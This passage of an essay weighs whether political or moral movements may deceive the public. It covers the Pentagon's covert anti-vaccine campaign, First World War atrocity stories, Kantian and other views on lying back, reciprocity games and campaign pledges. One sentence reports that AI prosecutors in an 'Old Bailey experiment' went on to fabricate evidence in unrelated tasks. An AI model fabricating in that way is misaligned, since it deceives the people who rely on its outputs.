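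Exposure brought the Pentagon some embarrassment and tighter rules. The Philippine Senate held hearings. *US admits to Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (The Star, 2024) describes a document in which the Pentagon admitted to Manila that it had questioned the vaccine's safety and said its oversight had since improved. The Pentagon also withdrew parts of an order that had let commanders bypass American ambassadors. But its audit found that the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, had done too little to hide where the accounts came from. In February 2024 the same company won a $493 million contract to continue providing secret influence services.

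Neither case shows how many people thought worse of the United States afterwards. The public learned about the anti-vaccine posts in June 2024, about three years after they had stopped. A loss of support that comes so late will not deter a group that expects to settle the contest first. Exposure is also uncertain. If one covert campaign in ten came to light, a group would have to lose 70 points of support when exposed for the average loss to reach the 7 points that restraint needs in the model.

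Manipulation may harm other people more than the side that uses it. TimesLIVE reports that the CIA once ran a fake hepatitis vaccination programme in Pakistan as cover for its search for Osama bin Laden. When people found out, some turned against an unrelated polio campaign and attacked health workers, which contributed to polio's return.

### Atrocity stories from the First World War

During the First World War, Allied propaganda included a false story that Germany had a factory for turning human corpses into fat. Many people later learned that the story was false. The best-known claim about the delayed harm of propaganda is that remembering this story made them slower to believe true reports of the Holocaust.

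Some people did make the connection at the time. In September 1942 a cable from Switzerland reported that the Nazis were murdering Jews in Poland, and repeated a rumour that they were making soap and fertiliser from the bodies. The American magazine *The Christian Century*, quoted by War History Online, called the parallel with the corpse factory "too striking to be overlooked." In August 1943 Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, the chairman of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, wrote that reports from Poland reminded him of the corpse factory story, which he called "a grotesque lie".

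These remarks show that educated people used the old lie as a reason for doubt, but not that they would have believed the reports without it. The Nazis' crimes had no precedent, and someone who found them unimaginable could have cited the corpse factory story to justify a disbelief they already felt. The rumour about soap also made the comparison unusually easy. The lie probably made disbelief more respectable, but nobody can say how many people's minds it changed.

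In December 1914 the British government appointed James Bryce, a historian and diplomat, to investigate German conduct in Belgium. His committee's lurid report did a great deal to turn foreign opinion against Germany, especially in the United States, as History Ireland's *James Bryce and the politics of inhumanity* recounts. Between the wars, writers on propaganda concluded that the Allies had made up such stories, and so dismissed real killings along with invented ones. The historians John Horne and Alan Kramer have since drawn attention to the murder of about 6,000 Belgian civilians in 1914, as the history blog Roads to the Great War (2018) explains.

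Manipulation is a serious risk for any side that has a good case, because one exposed lie can discredit its true evidence. A side with no true evidence doesn't face this risk. If a reporter discovered that the ombudsman campaign had never counted the signatures on the street, readers might also doubt the auditors' genuine findings.

A group can also suffer for stories it did not invent. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online points out that atrocity stories sold newspapers, and that journalists and intellectuals often supported official propaganda voluntarily. A movement that tolerates lies from its allies may therefore lose credibility even if its leaders are careful.

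Britain benefited quickly from the stories, while it was still fighting and wanted American support, but the disbelief lasted for decades, long after the war had ended. The people it harmed most in 1942 were the Jews whose murder the cable reported, and they had no part in the original lie. This is a weak warning to a selfish propagandist, but it should matter a good deal to a movement that cares about future generations.

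### Deceiving one's own side

A movement that deceives outsiders still needs accurate information itself, if only to decide which policies to support. Its members read its public messages, and most have no better private source. A volunteer who learns about the ombudsman from the one-sentence leaflet will believe the delays improved laws and never hear about the hospital. The leaders could circulate a second, honest account among themselves, but then they would have to hide it from the volunteers as well as the voters.

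A movement that spreads a falsehood would also have a reason to deceive its own best speakers, because people seem to argue more persuasively for a false claim when they believe it. In the experiment with human advisers, Jones and colleagues found that people arguing for a false answer succeeded 43% of the time if they had originally chosen it themselves, but only 26% of the time if they had thought it wrong. The samples were small, and the questions were mostly about physics.

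Manipulation can also make it harder for a movement to correct its own mistakes. In *Lying for the Cause* (2014), Jeff Kaufman wrote a short imaginary version of Alexander's Facebook quarrel with the activist, who complains in it about "calling out your own allies for minor missteps." If a movement takes that attitude, a member who finds an error has to choose between reporting it and seeming loyal. Errors that flatter the cause will tend to survive, since members can still safely point out the others.

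Kaufman's version of Alexander argues that groups with better norms attract converts, so underhanded tactics trade "minor short term gain for major long term loss." A movement that lies may also lose members who care about accuracy, and they are the people most likely to notice when it is wrong. Kaufman admits that nobody has a good sense of how large such effects are, and his dialogue is an argument rather than evidence.

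The Pentagon's campaign is a real example, although an army is not a movement. At least six senior State Department officials objected to the plan, but the military went ahead. When Facebook complained in 2020, the Pentagon promised to stop spreading propaganda about Covid-19, but the posts continued. Facebook's staff then complained to the new president's National Security Council, where a senior official was shocked to learn of the posts about pigs. The council ordered an end to the anti-vaccine messages, but some still appeared afterward. A later review found that military leaders had too little control over their contractors. It also found other messages that were far outside any acceptable military purpose.

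Secrecy probably made all of this easier. Only a small group knew about the programme, and the diplomats best placed to see its risks could no longer stop it. It is less clear whether deceiving Filipinos made officers more willing to mislead their own colleagues, because people in a badly run programme can ignore orders without any such change. The Old Bailey experiment hints that deception can spread in this way, since its AI prosecutors went on to fabricate in unrelated tasks, but the setting was very different.

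Nobody has measured this harm in a political or moral movement, so its size is a matter of judgement. Unlike the other two, it doesn't depend on exposure. Even if nobody discovers the manipulation, the movement's volunteers are still misinformed. The harm can begin with the first misleading leaflet, and it grows as new members join who have heard only the misleading version.

This harm matters most after a victory. Suppose the ombudsman campaign wins, and the country gives the new official power over every law. The people who run the office will probably come from the movement, and many of them will think that delays are harmless, so they will have no reason to watch for another case like the hospital.

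## Is it permissible to answer manipulation in kind?

Suppose that a week before the country votes on whether to create the ombudsman for future generations, opponents use AI to send voters thousands of messages from people who don't exist. Each describes a relative who died on the way to a distant hospital because the ombudsman had blocked a nearer one. The campaign for the ombudsman could respond in the same way, by inventing thousands of mothers whose children are healthy because the ombudsman delayed a careless law on drinking water.

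Sending these messages might wrong somebody even if it wins the vote. Philosophers disagree about how much one side's wrongdoing changes what the other side is allowed to do.

### Kant and the murderer at the door

Immanuel Kant, the 18th-century German philosopher, seems to have thought that nobody may ever lie. In his best-known example, a murderer comes to your door and asks whether your friend is at home. Kant says you must not lie, and that a liar is responsible even for unforeseeable consequences. If you say your friend has gone out, and your friend has in fact slipped out unnoticed and meets the murderer in the street, you share the blame for the death. On this view the campaign may not invent a single mother, whatever its opponents have done.

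*The Right to Lie* (Korsgaard, 1986) defends the ideal behind Kant's ban on lying but not the ban itself. It argues that two of Kant's several statements of his basic moral principle lead to different conclusions about whether one may lie to the murderer.

Under the Formula of Universal Law, people should act only on rules that everyone could follow. Korsgaard reads it as a practical test, which an action passes if it would still achieve its purpose when everyone in the same situation did it. A false promise to repay a loan fails, because nobody would lend money if all such promises were false. Lying to the murderer passes, because he assumes you don't know he is a murderer and would believe you even if everyone lied to murderers. Korsgaard says his own deception has put him in "a morally unprotected position".

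The Formula of Humanity requires people to treat others as ends and never merely as means. Korsgaard takes this to rule out any treatment that the other person could not possibly agree to. Nobody can agree to a lie while it is deceiving them, because they would have to know it was a lie. The liar uses the listener's reason as a tool by working out which claims will produce the desired action. This is wrong even when the listener is a murderer. The same reasoning also condemns tidying up an anecdote or choosing an emphasis to get the right reaction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the claim that only rational persuasion is ever legitimate as a radical conclusion that few would accept.

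Korsgaard's solution is to apply the two formulas differently. In ordinary life, people should follow the Formula of Humanity. When following it would make them a tool of evil, they should treat it as a goal to work towards instead of a rule to obey, but the Formula of Universal Law still binds them. So they may lie to the murderer, and Korsgaard thinks a person of good character would.

Korsgaard's permission to lie depends on the other person's methods, not their aims. She says plainly that it doesn't allow lying to people just because their purposes seem bad. Her view therefore doesn't support the disarmament argument, which appeals to the danger of letting worse values win. It might support retaliation on the ground that the opponents are deceptive.

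But the rivals' deception permits lying only to the rivals. If a rival posed as a volunteer and asked about the campaign's plans, the campaign could lie about them. The invented mothers would deceive voters, who have deceived nobody. Inventing them would probably also fail the Formula of Universal Law. Voters believe testimony because most of it is genuine. If every campaign invented witnesses whenever its rival did, and rivals did so often, voters would stop believing witnesses.

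Korsgaard also applies Kant's test of whether you could announce your rule in advance without defeating its purpose. You could announce that you lie to murderers and still deceive a murderer who thinks you don't know he is one. But if a campaign announced that it would invent witnesses whenever its opponents did, it could hardly expect voters to believe its next witness.

She ends by suggesting that individuals need something like Kant's laws of war, which let nations fight while keeping peace as their goal. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant forbids tactics such as assassination and breaking the terms of a surrender because they destroy the trust that a later peace would need. Fabricated testimony seems a good candidate for a similar ban, since people who have stopped believing witnesses can't easily return to honest debate.

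### Lying to liars and to enemies

In *Lying*, first published in 1978, the philosopher Sissela Bok (1999) allows more exceptions than Kant but makes liars justify them. They must first look for an honest alternative. If they find none, they must be able to defend the lie in public to reasonable people, including those it would affect. She sets this demanding standard partly because a lie affects people besides its target. WWURA's *Lying*, a review of the book, quotes her warning about trust in other people's truthfulness: "when this trust shatters or wears away, institutions collapse."

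A common excuse for lying to liars is that they have lost their right to the truth. Bok argues that even if a liar has no grounds to complain when you lie back, your lie can still harm other people, general trust and your own character. In the ombudsman case, the voters had grounds to complain about the invented mothers even though the opponents did not.

Lying to enemies is easier to excuse because it can be self-defence. Bok accepts that people may use deceit against a threat wherever they may use force. She worries that people are too quick to see others as enemies, and that lies meant for an enemy also mislead friends and bystanders. Her exception gives the campaign little justification, because few people would say it may use force against its opponents for sending false messages, and its own false messages would not be addressed to those opponents.

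Self-defence is a common excuse outside politics too. Charles Sherwood examines it in business negotiations, along with appeals to consent, the greater good, duty to a client and practicality. He concludes that none of them makes lying in business less wrong than lying elsewhere.

### Fung's four conditions

The political scientist Archon Fung (2005), in *Deliberation Before the Revolution*, writes for people who think citizens should settle public questions by exchanging reasons, but who live where power is unequal and opponents won't listen. He rejects the idea that such people must use persuasion alone, writing that "no sensible political ethic can require unilateral political disarmament." He also rejects the idea that anything goes until society becomes fairer. His four conditions lie between these extremes, and the campaign could apply them as follows:

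- Fidelity is loyalty to reasoned public decision-making and to the liberal society in which it takes place, even when it produces some bad decisions. The campaign must be willing to lose an honest vote.
- Charity means assuming that opponents will argue in good faith until they show otherwise. The false messages might come from a rogue supporter or a contractor, so the campaign should ask the opponents to disown them.
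- Exhaustion means making reasonable efforts at persuasion before trying anything else. The campaign should publish proof that the patients don't exist and challenge the opponents to debate the hospital's real history.
- Proportionality means matching the response to how far the opponents have rejected reasoned debate and the values behind it. If they refuse to stop, the campaign could picket their offices, shame their donors or organise a boycott of the firm that sends the messages.

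Fung's main example is a 2001 protest at Harvard, where students and workers occupied administrative offices for 21 days to demand a living wage. The university's president objected that coercion had no place where people should settle matters by discussion. Fung replies that wages had never been open to fair discussion. An earlier committee of three administrators and five professors had found Harvard's pay fair and competitive. In this case, coercion led to a better discussion. After the occupation, the university set up a new committee that included students and union members, and this committee found that pay for Harvard's poorest workers fell short.

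Fung never mentions deception, and his argument would be hard to extend to it. He models it on civil disobedience, in which people break a rule openly and explain why. The administrators at Harvard knew who the protesters in their offices were and what they wanted, and could judge whether they had a point. The invented mothers would work only while voters didn't know what the campaign was doing.

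Fung also considers opponents so hostile or powerful that reasoned debate is impossible. He says activists may then use the full range of "otherwise permissible political tactics". This is his broadest permission, but it can't justify inventing witnesses, because it covers only tactics that are already acceptable.

Fung's later work puts more weight on restraint. In *Saving Democracy from Ourselves*, he compares democracy to a common pasture that people ruin when each takes as much as they can, and argues that democracy survives only if both leaders and citizens limit the pursuit of their own interests.

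### Estlund and fighting fire with fire

The philosopher David Estlund comes closer to permitting deception, because he judges breaches of civility partly by whether they help the public reach a good decision. *Deliberation Down and Dirty* (Estlund, 2001) compares two meetings. One is an imaginary local meeting where residents discuss whether public money should pay for high school sports uniforms, and everyone has a fair chance to speak. Chanting or shouting out of turn there would be wrong.

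The other meeting took place at Ohio State University in February 1998, when the US government wanted support for bombing Iraq. The government gave CNN exclusive broadcast rights, and CNN screened the speakers but broadcast the event as an "International Town Meeting". Protesters chanted and heckled. Estlund thinks they were justified because viewers would otherwise have mistaken a managed event for an open debate. He believes the protest also exposed how poorly officials could answer questions about whether America gave the same treatment to all governments that abused human rights, and whether the likely benefits of bombing justified the danger to Iraqi civilians.

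Estlund (2006) develops this into a general account in *Democracy and the Real Speech Situation*. He compares civility to the duty to drive on the right in the United States, which lapses if most people start driving on the left. When others abandon high standards of debate, he argues, a looser duty replaces the original one. People may then breach the usual standards to offset a distortion, but only in proportion to it and only on behalf of views that power has denied a fair hearing.

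Where people protest also matters. If rich farming groups have bought support for subsidies, Estlund would let protesters play recordings of cash registers and mooing cattle outside the legislature, but not during a debate inside it. Legislative debates can come closer to the ideal, and people who object to the stricter rules can protest elsewhere.

For Estlund, one breach can offset another without making the debate look more reasonable. If you put a gun to my head and I put one to yours, he says, we haven't restored a calm discussion, but your threat has less power to skew the result. The campaign might defend its invented mothers in the same way, arguing that its lies would push voters back after the opponents' lies had pushed them in one direction.

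The comparison with Ohio State fails here. The chanting drew attention to real questions, and anyone watching could decide whether the protesters had a point, but the invented mothers would not help voters judge the ombudsman. They would also be an unreliable counterweight, because the campaign can't know how many votes the opponents' lies have moved or how many its own will move back. Estlund's examples are protest, emotional appeals and power politics, not lies to the public.

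He comes close to defending deception once, when he counts the counterfeit passes that protesters may have used to get into the Ohio meeting among the tactics that seem justified there. But a false pass deceives the people who control the door, and it lets the audience hear more. By the same reasoning, the campaign could send an undercover volunteer into the opponents' office to find proof that the patients are invented, since this would deceive the manipulators in order to inform the voters.

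Force can be gentler than deception, even when it causes more disturbance. Korsgaard suggests that if you can throw the murderer off your porch without seriously hurting him, you treat him more like a human being by doing that than by lying to him, because he at least knows what you are doing.

Estlund's permission is still easy to abuse, since almost every movement thinks the powerful have denied it a fair hearing. Breaches can also provoke further breaches, and he says people must weigh that risk as they would before civil disobedience. Talisse (2023), in *Democracy, Civility, and Semantic Descent*, argues that deeply divided citizens can assure each other of their commitment to democracy by keeping to norms of civility. A side that breaks those norms weakens that assurance, even if it has a good reason.

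### The voters have wronged nobody

The main objection to answering manipulation in kind is that the campaign would be lying to the same voters its opponents lied to, not to the opponents. If someone steals your bicycle, you may be entitled to take it back from them, but not to take one from a passer-by. Inventing mothers is more like robbing the passer-by. A right to lie to liars is therefore little help in public persuasion.

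The campaign might answer, with some justification, that voters know what campaigns are like and have accepted the risk. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) imagines Anna arguing with Bob about abortion and hiding some true facts about fetal development because she thinks they would lead him to the wrong conclusion. Breakey thinks she wrongs Bob, since he hasn't agreed to this and the tactic would stop working if he knew about it. But this objection is weaker if Bob knows she is acting as an advocate, because he can then look elsewhere for the other side.

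So the one-sentence message about six improved laws is probably less wrong in a leaflet with the campaign's name on it than from a volunteer who seems neutral. But the campaign's name doesn't excuse the invented mothers. Breakey thinks even open advocates should not lie, and a voter who expects a leaflet to be one-sided has not agreed to be given invented testimony.

A better reply is that honesty may leave the voters worse off. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the opponents' lies turn a 55–45 win into a 47–53 defeat, and that the invented mothers would win the eight votes back. If the campaign refuses to lie, it keeps its conscience clear, but the country gets a result it would have rejected in an honest debate. So the voters seem to have their own reason to want the campaign to retaliate.

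This makes the case less like robbing a passer-by, because the people the campaign deceives would also benefit. But the final vote doesn't show how the lies affect each of them. Suppose each side's messages fool 20 voters in every 100 and change the votes of eight of them. If only the opponents lie, 20 people hold a false belief, but if both sides lie, as many as 40 do, even though the changed votes cancel out and the result is the same as after an honest debate. Some of the extra 20 would have supported the ombudsman anyway, so the campaign gained no votes by deceiving them. They will also still hold a false belief about drinking water the next time it is debated.

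Voters also seem unlikely to choose this remedy. To ask their permission to counter one lie with another, the campaign would have to tell them about the first, and once they knew, they would have little use for the second. The campaign could warn them that the patients are fake through any channel it could use to present thousands of invented mothers.

The reply therefore works only where a lie would succeed and an honest warning would fail. This may be rare for a side with good evidence. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, freedom to lie made debunking only about one point more effective. The difference could be greater just before a vote, when few people will check anything, or among voters who distrust the campaign. These voters might dismiss its warning as spin but believe a moving story from an apparent stranger.

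In such a case, someone who judges actions only by their results could have a real argument for lying. They would need good reason to think that the lie would work, that their side was right, and that losing would do more harm than deceiving people. The campaign's confidence alone would not be enough, because its opponents may believe the same about their own lies.

Colin Marshall argues in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* that even when good consequences justify lying to persuade someone, a reason against the lie remains. The liar may owe an apology, and the person deceived has some reasonable basis for resentment. A campaign that sincerely regarded its lie as an emergency measure should therefore be willing to confess after the vote. Most campaigns would refuse because a confession would discredit their victory, and they would then have to keep deceiving voters long after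 the emergency had ended.

### Three arrows against the swastika

In 1932 the German Social Democrats faced a similar choice against the Nazis, though over emotional propaganda rather than fabricated testimony. Sergei Chakhotin, a Russian biologist who had worked with Ivan Pavlov, believed the Nazis were conditioning the public with symbols, salutes and slogans, much as Pavlov had conditioned his dogs. He thought the Social Democrats' reasoned speeches reached only a minority, and he urged the party to use emotional propaganda of its own.

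Chakhotin worked with Carlo Mierendorff, a Social Democratic politician in the state of Hesse. They promoted a raised fist, the greeting "Freiheit!" (freedom), and a symbol of three diagonal arrows that supporters could paint over a swastika. Campaigners there used these methods, along with flags and marches, before the state election of 19 June 1932.

In his book *The Rape of the Masses* (1940), Chakhotin later presented the campaign as a successful experiment. By his account, the Social Democrats did better where they used his methods than where they kept to the old ones. Across Hesse, their share of the vote did rise, from 21.4% in November 1931 to 23.1%. But the Nazis' share rose much more, from 37.1% to 44.0%. The Communists' share fell, so some of the Social Democrats' new voters may have come from them. Local branches willing to try new methods may also have been more active already.

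The historian Donna Harsch, in *German Social Democracy and the Rise of Nazism* (1993), describes how the new style excited party members while many leaders doubted it. Raising members' spirits was an achievement, but a smaller one than winning people back from Hitler. In the national election that July, the Social Democrats won 21.6%, down from 24.5% in 1930. Chakhotin blamed leaders who had adopted his ideas too late and too timidly. Mass unemployment and political violence also affected the vote, so the results can't show whether he was right.

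The arrows are much easier to defend than invented witnesses. Nobody could mistake them for evidence, and they openly showed passers-by that the Nazis had opponents. Estlund's argument applies well to them, because a frightened public might otherwise have thought resistance had collapsed. Chakhotin's theory is harder to defend than his symbol. He wanted to condition people who had done nothing wrong because he thought most of them would not respond to reasons. Using a symbol to encourage people who already have reasons to resist does not treat them this way.

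### Ellul on democracies that use propaganda

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul thought that even successful propaganda for democracy would damage it. In *Propaganda* (1962), he argued that a democracy attacked by propaganda can hardly avoid producing its own. But people who learn their democratic opinions through slogans and repetition may sincerely support democracy without learning to weigh opposing views or tolerate those who hold them, as democracy requires. Ellul also thought that modern propaganda often works best with accurate facts, so requiring it to be true would not remove the danger.

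The Hesse election could not test this prediction, because Hitler became chancellor seven months later. The strongest version of Ellul's claim seems wrong, since Britain and the United States produced a great deal of propaganda during the Second World War and kept holding free elections afterwards. A weaker version, that propaganda gradually makes citizens worse at judging for themselves, is more plausible but much harder to test.

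If the weaker version is true, it matters more to some movements than to others. A movement that wants clean rivers might get them by manipulating voters, and the rivers would be just as clean. But if a movement wants people to choose their long-run future by thinking carefully about it, it cannot reach that goal by making them worse at thinking. The ombudsman campaign has some of both aims. It could create the office by inventing mothers, but the office is meant to make a country think harder before it acts. Its powers would then depend on voters who had supported it because of a false story about drinking water.

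## Can rivals keep each other honest through reciprocity?

The ombudsman campaign would never have thought of inventing mothers if its opponents had stayed honest. Groups that expect to meet again can give each other a reason to stay honest through a reciprocity norm, a rule that each side keeps as long as the others do. The activist in Alexander's Facebook quarrel thought this was hopeless because nothing he did would change his enemies' behavior. He may be wrong if the contest has many rounds and each side can see what the other is doing.

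### How repetition sustains restraint

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each side gets 0 if both hold back and −8 if both manipulate. A lone manipulator gets 5 and its victim gets −13. Suppose the two sides play this game repeatedly, and each holds back until it sees the other manipulate, then manipulates in every later round. A side that manipulates first gains 5 points in that round and loses 8 in each round after that.

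How much those losses matter depends on the discount factor, δ, which is what a point in the next round is worth today. It is below 1 if a group is impatient or if the contest might end before the next round. The later losses add up to 8δ + 8δ² + 8δ³ + …, which equals 8δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is therefore worthwhile when 5 is no more than 8δ/(1 − δ), which means that δ must be at least 5/13, or about 0.38.

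This condition is easy to satisfy. Two patient groups could keep a truce even if the contest had a 60% chance of ending after each round. The threat is also believable, because a selfish group that expects its rival to manipulate does better by manipulating too.

The condition gets much stricter if cheating takes time to notice, because the cheat collects 5 points every round until then. With a delay of n rounds, δⁿ must be at least 5/13. The last column shows the highest chance of the contest ending after each round that still meets this condition, if the groups are otherwise perfectly patient.

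| Rounds before the victim notices | Lowest discount factor | Highest chance of ending each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 62% |
| 2 | 0.62 | 38% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 9% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 5% |

A group will hold back only if it cares at least 38% as much about the day its cheating is exposed as it does about today. A church that expects to exist for centuries might care that much about an exposure four years away, but a candidate who faces voters in six weeks probably won't.

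Random checks sustain honesty more easily than detection after a fixed delay. If the victim has a one in ten chance of noticing in each round, cheating lasts ten rounds on average, but the discount factor needed to keep rivals honest is 0.86, compared with 0.91 for a fixed delay of ten rounds, because some cheaters lose their gains almost at once.

All this assumes that cheating doesn't end the contest. Suppose one successful round gives a manipulator some chance of securing its 5 points a round permanently, and otherwise its rival retaliates as before. If that chance is above 8 in 13, or about 62%, the threat of retaliation no longer deters manipulation at all. Patience then increases the temptation to cheat, because the group that cares most about the future gains the most from securing those points permanently.

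### When everyone knows which round is the last

Suppose both sides know the contest ends after ten rounds. Neither can punish manipulation in the tenth round, so both will manipulate then. Since honesty in the ninth round can't change that, both will manipulate in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Every election campaign has a last round of this kind. A political party will return for the next election and has a reputation to protect, but neither is true of many groups that advertise during a campaign. A group that can disband after the election has little reason to fear retaliation in the next one. During a 2013 Senate race in Massachusetts, a group called Americans for Progressive Action spent more than $1.1 million within two weeks of appearing, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Mass. Senate race*.

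The unravelling happens only if the contest is a prisoner's dilemma, as it is when both sides care only about winning. Advocates who want the right values to win, and aren't too sure that theirs are right, are in an assurance game instead, and could stay honest until polling day if they trusted each other.

### Mistakes and false accusations

In 1980 Robert Axelrod invited other game theorists to submit short computer programs that would play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against each other, as Alexander recounts in *The Early Christian Strategy*. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. Each program had an accurate record of what its opponent had done, but rival campaigns often don't know whether the other side has manipulated people, because they disagree about where manipulation begins.

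Permanent retaliation copes badly with mistakes. If each round brings a 5% chance that one honest side wrongly concludes the other has cheated, the truce is more likely than not to have ended after 14 rounds. Tit for tat does somewhat better, but a single false alarm starts a feud even though neither side wanted to break the truce. One side punishes an offence that never happened, the other retaliates, and they alternate between payoffs of 5 and −13, averaging −4 each per round.

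Forgiveness can end the feud. If both sides let an apparent offence pass one time in three, a false alarm leads to an average of two acts of retaliation before the feud stops. But forgiveness also benefits real cheats, so the discount factor needed for restraint rises from 0.38 to 0.58. If a group forgave more than 62% of offences, even a perfectly patient rival would be tempted to cheat.

Constantin's *Contrite Strategies and The Need For Standards* summarises a 1996 paper on another remedy, "contrite" tit for tat, which tracks whether each player is in good or bad standing. A player who cheats by mistake falls into bad standing and accepts the punishment without retaliating. A campaign that had sent out a false statistic could likewise accept a week of embarrassing publicity. But this works only if both sides agree that an offence took place. A campaign that thinks its granddaughter message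 was fair moral argument will see the punishment as a new attack.

A 1996 pledge between two Massachusetts politicians, John Kerry and William Weld, apparently went wrong this way. A commenter on the blog that published the 2012 agreement described below recalled that both men broke the pledge repeatedly and ended up blaming each other.

### Punishments that don't add to the damage

Rivals can reciprocate without answering manipulation with manipulation. In the model, a rival who retaliates that way loses 2 points and does 3 points of damage to everyone.

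Even for a selfish victim, exposing the manipulator may be better than manipulating in return. Suppose exposure reduces the manipulator's take from 10 points to 4. The manipulator ends up at −1, worse off than if it had stayed honest. The victim ends up at −7, compared with −8 if it had manipulated in return. This requires exposure to undo more than half of the manipulation's effect, which is hard if the public has already made up its mind.

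Rivals can also stop helping each other. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014), an essay by Brian Tomasik, advises groups to help people with different values when this requires little sacrifice, and to stop if those people turn out to be uncooperative. Its example is a fair where fans of two text editors, Emacs and Vi, each run a booth. Each club can help organise the whole fair or work only on its own booth, and each loses half as much from a rival's new recruit as it gains from one of its own. Each club scores 10 if both help with the whole fair and 7.5 if neither does. If only one helps, it scores −2.5 and the other scores 20.

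If the fair happens every year, the threat to withdraw help keeps both clubs cooperating only when the discount factor is at least 0.8. This threshold is higher than 0.38 because each club loses only 2.5 points a year when the truce breaks down. Refusing to cooperate is therefore a weak punishment between rivals who gain little from cooperating. It should work better between parties that need each other's votes to pass laws.

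The essay also treats the rule against lying as stronger than the rule against encroaching on other people. So a group could make its favours depend on how a rival behaves, but stay honest regardless. It would refuse to share a platform with a manipulative rival or back that rival's bills, but it would still tell voters the truth.

The Center on Long-Term Risk essay advises against cheating even in secret, because one slip could ruin a group's reputation, though it acknowledges that this advice may involve "a little bit of faith". It adds that checking whether a large organisation has kept its side of a bargain can take more resources than the bargain is worth.

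### The People's Pledge

The most successful recent truce between rival campaigns covered money rather than honesty. In January 2012 Scott Brown, a Republican senator for Massachusetts, and Elizabeth Warren, his Democratic challenger, agreed to try to keep outside groups' advertisements out of their race. *Warren and Brown sign agreement to fend off third party advertising* (Blue Mass Group, 2012) reproduces the agreement. If an outside group advertised for one candidate or against the other on television, radio or the internet, the candidate it favoured had to give half the advertisement's cost to a charity of the opponent's choice. The candidate had three days to pay after learning the details. Party committees counted as outside groups.

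The pledge was tested early, when two groups bought small amounts of advertising for Brown. In March he agreed to pay $1,000 and $34,545 to an autism charity. In August, Bierman (2012) reported in *Warren, Brown's pledge on third-party ads holds* that interest groups had spent more than $90 million on Senate races in 16 states, while Massachusetts had been almost free of their advertisements since January.

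Common Cause, an advocacy group that wants limits on political money, compared the whole Massachusetts race with competitive Senate races in Virginia, Wisconsin and Ohio. Outside spending made up 9% of the total in Massachusetts and an average of 57% in the other three. The group also found that 36% of television advertisements in Massachusetts were negative, against more than 80% elsewhere, according to GBH's *Markey calls for People's Pledge, Gomez balks* (2013). Comparing four races in different states can't show that the pledge caused the whole difference, and a negative advertisement can be honest. But the pledge could plausibly have reduced attacks, because without the outside groups the candidates had to put their own names to every attack, and Bierman found them unwilling to risk annoying voters.

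The pledge probably held largely because Brown paid his penalties promptly, which showed that he meant to keep his word. An outside group that advertised for him after that would have embarrassed him publicly and drained his campaign's funds. The size of the penalty doesn't explain why the pledge held, because if a group spent $1 million for Brown, his campaign would lose only $500,000 and his side would still be $500,000 ahead.

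Both candidates also expected to benefit. Before the pledge, groups had spent about $3 million on advertisements against Brown and more than $1.6 million on advertisements against Warren, and each side feared more of them. The race was close, and both candidates could raise enough money to do without the groups' help. Their consultants gained too, since all the advertising now went through the campaigns. Bierman reports that analysts thought few other races met these conditions.

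The pledge covered broadcast, cable, satellite and online advertising but not telephone calls, and some of the money went to those instead. Dooling (2012) found that Crossroads GPS, a conservative group that did not have to name its donors, spent $215,875 on recorded calls attacking Warren. Journalists and opponents find such calls harder to monitor than television advertisements. Any truce that punishes people for their allies' behaviour also invites a trick that a commenter on Blue Mass Group spotted. A secret supporter of Brown could run advertisements against him that seemed to come from Warren's side, forcing her to pay.

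The pledge did not spread far. In the 2013 race for the state's other Senate seat, the Democrat Edward Markey offered the same terms to the Republican Gabriel Gomez. Gomez refused, saying Markey could make the promise only because he had built up so much money. The Christian Science Monitor reports that outside groups then spent about $4.5 million to help Markey and $1.4 million to help Gomez. The pledge would have helped Gomez, who perhaps misjudged which side had more outside support. In 2014 three Democrats running for governor of Rhode Island agreed to a harsher version, in which the candidate who benefited from outside spending paid its full cost. WBUR's *Candidates Ramping Up Calls For People's Pledge* (2014), however, describes the pledge's later record in Massachusetts as spotty.

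### Party codes on AI

Some parties have made agreements about deception itself. Before Switzerland's federal elections in October 2023, the Social Democrats, the Centre, the Greens, the Liberal Greens and the Protestant Party signed a code on AI in campaigns (Swissinfo, *Swiss political parties agree to limit use of AI ahead of elections*, 2023). They promised to declare any use of AI in posters and advertisements, and not to use it in negative campaigns.

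Two large parties on the right stayed out of the code. The Free Democrats (FDP) had published a poster that July with a fictitious AI-generated photograph, which The Swiss Times' *Federal elections 2023* (2023) calls a first for a Swiss party. The FDP separately promised not to misuse AI, especially for deepfakes. The Swiss People's Party (SVP) objected that it would be hard to determine what the code covered, according to The Swiss Times' *Rules for Interacting with Artificial Intelligence by Political Parties* (2023). Franz Grüter, an SVP member of parliament, told Swissinfo (2023) that a code between parties would not stop private individuals or other political groups from running negative campaigns.

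Grüter was right about that, and the Brown–Warren pledge shows one way to deal with it, by making a party pay when its allies misbehave. The larger problem is that the Swiss code set no terms between the rivals who most needed them. Its five signatories came from the centre and left, so it bound them in contests with each other but left their restraint towards the SVP unilateral. The code's narrowness did help, because a party can tell whether it used AI to make a poster more easily than whether the poster is manipulative. But a ban on AI in negative campaigns also rules out accurate attacks made with AI.

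International IDEA's *Code of Conduct for the 2024 European Parliament Elections* was broader. Its signatories committed to preventing deliberate deception of the public, including through AI. It also encourages parties to promote compliance internally and to get their members to sign on. The European parties are federations of national parties, which make most of the posters and videos, so a federation's promise does little unless its members keep it too.

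An older agreement deals more directly with competition over values. In 2011 the World Council of Churches, the Vatican's council for interreligious dialogue and the World Evangelical Alliance jointly recommended that Christian missionaries not use deception, coercion or offers of money to win converts. Churches compete with one another for members, so this is partly an agreement between rivals. But the recommendations don't make honesty conditional on how other religions behave, and they set no penalty for missionaries who lie. The three bodies thought that missionaries who used deceit would betray the message they were trying to spread. That gives a church a reason to keep the rule without any threat of retaliation, though the reason carries most weight with people who already accept it.

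### Pledges and deepfakes in the 2026 midterms

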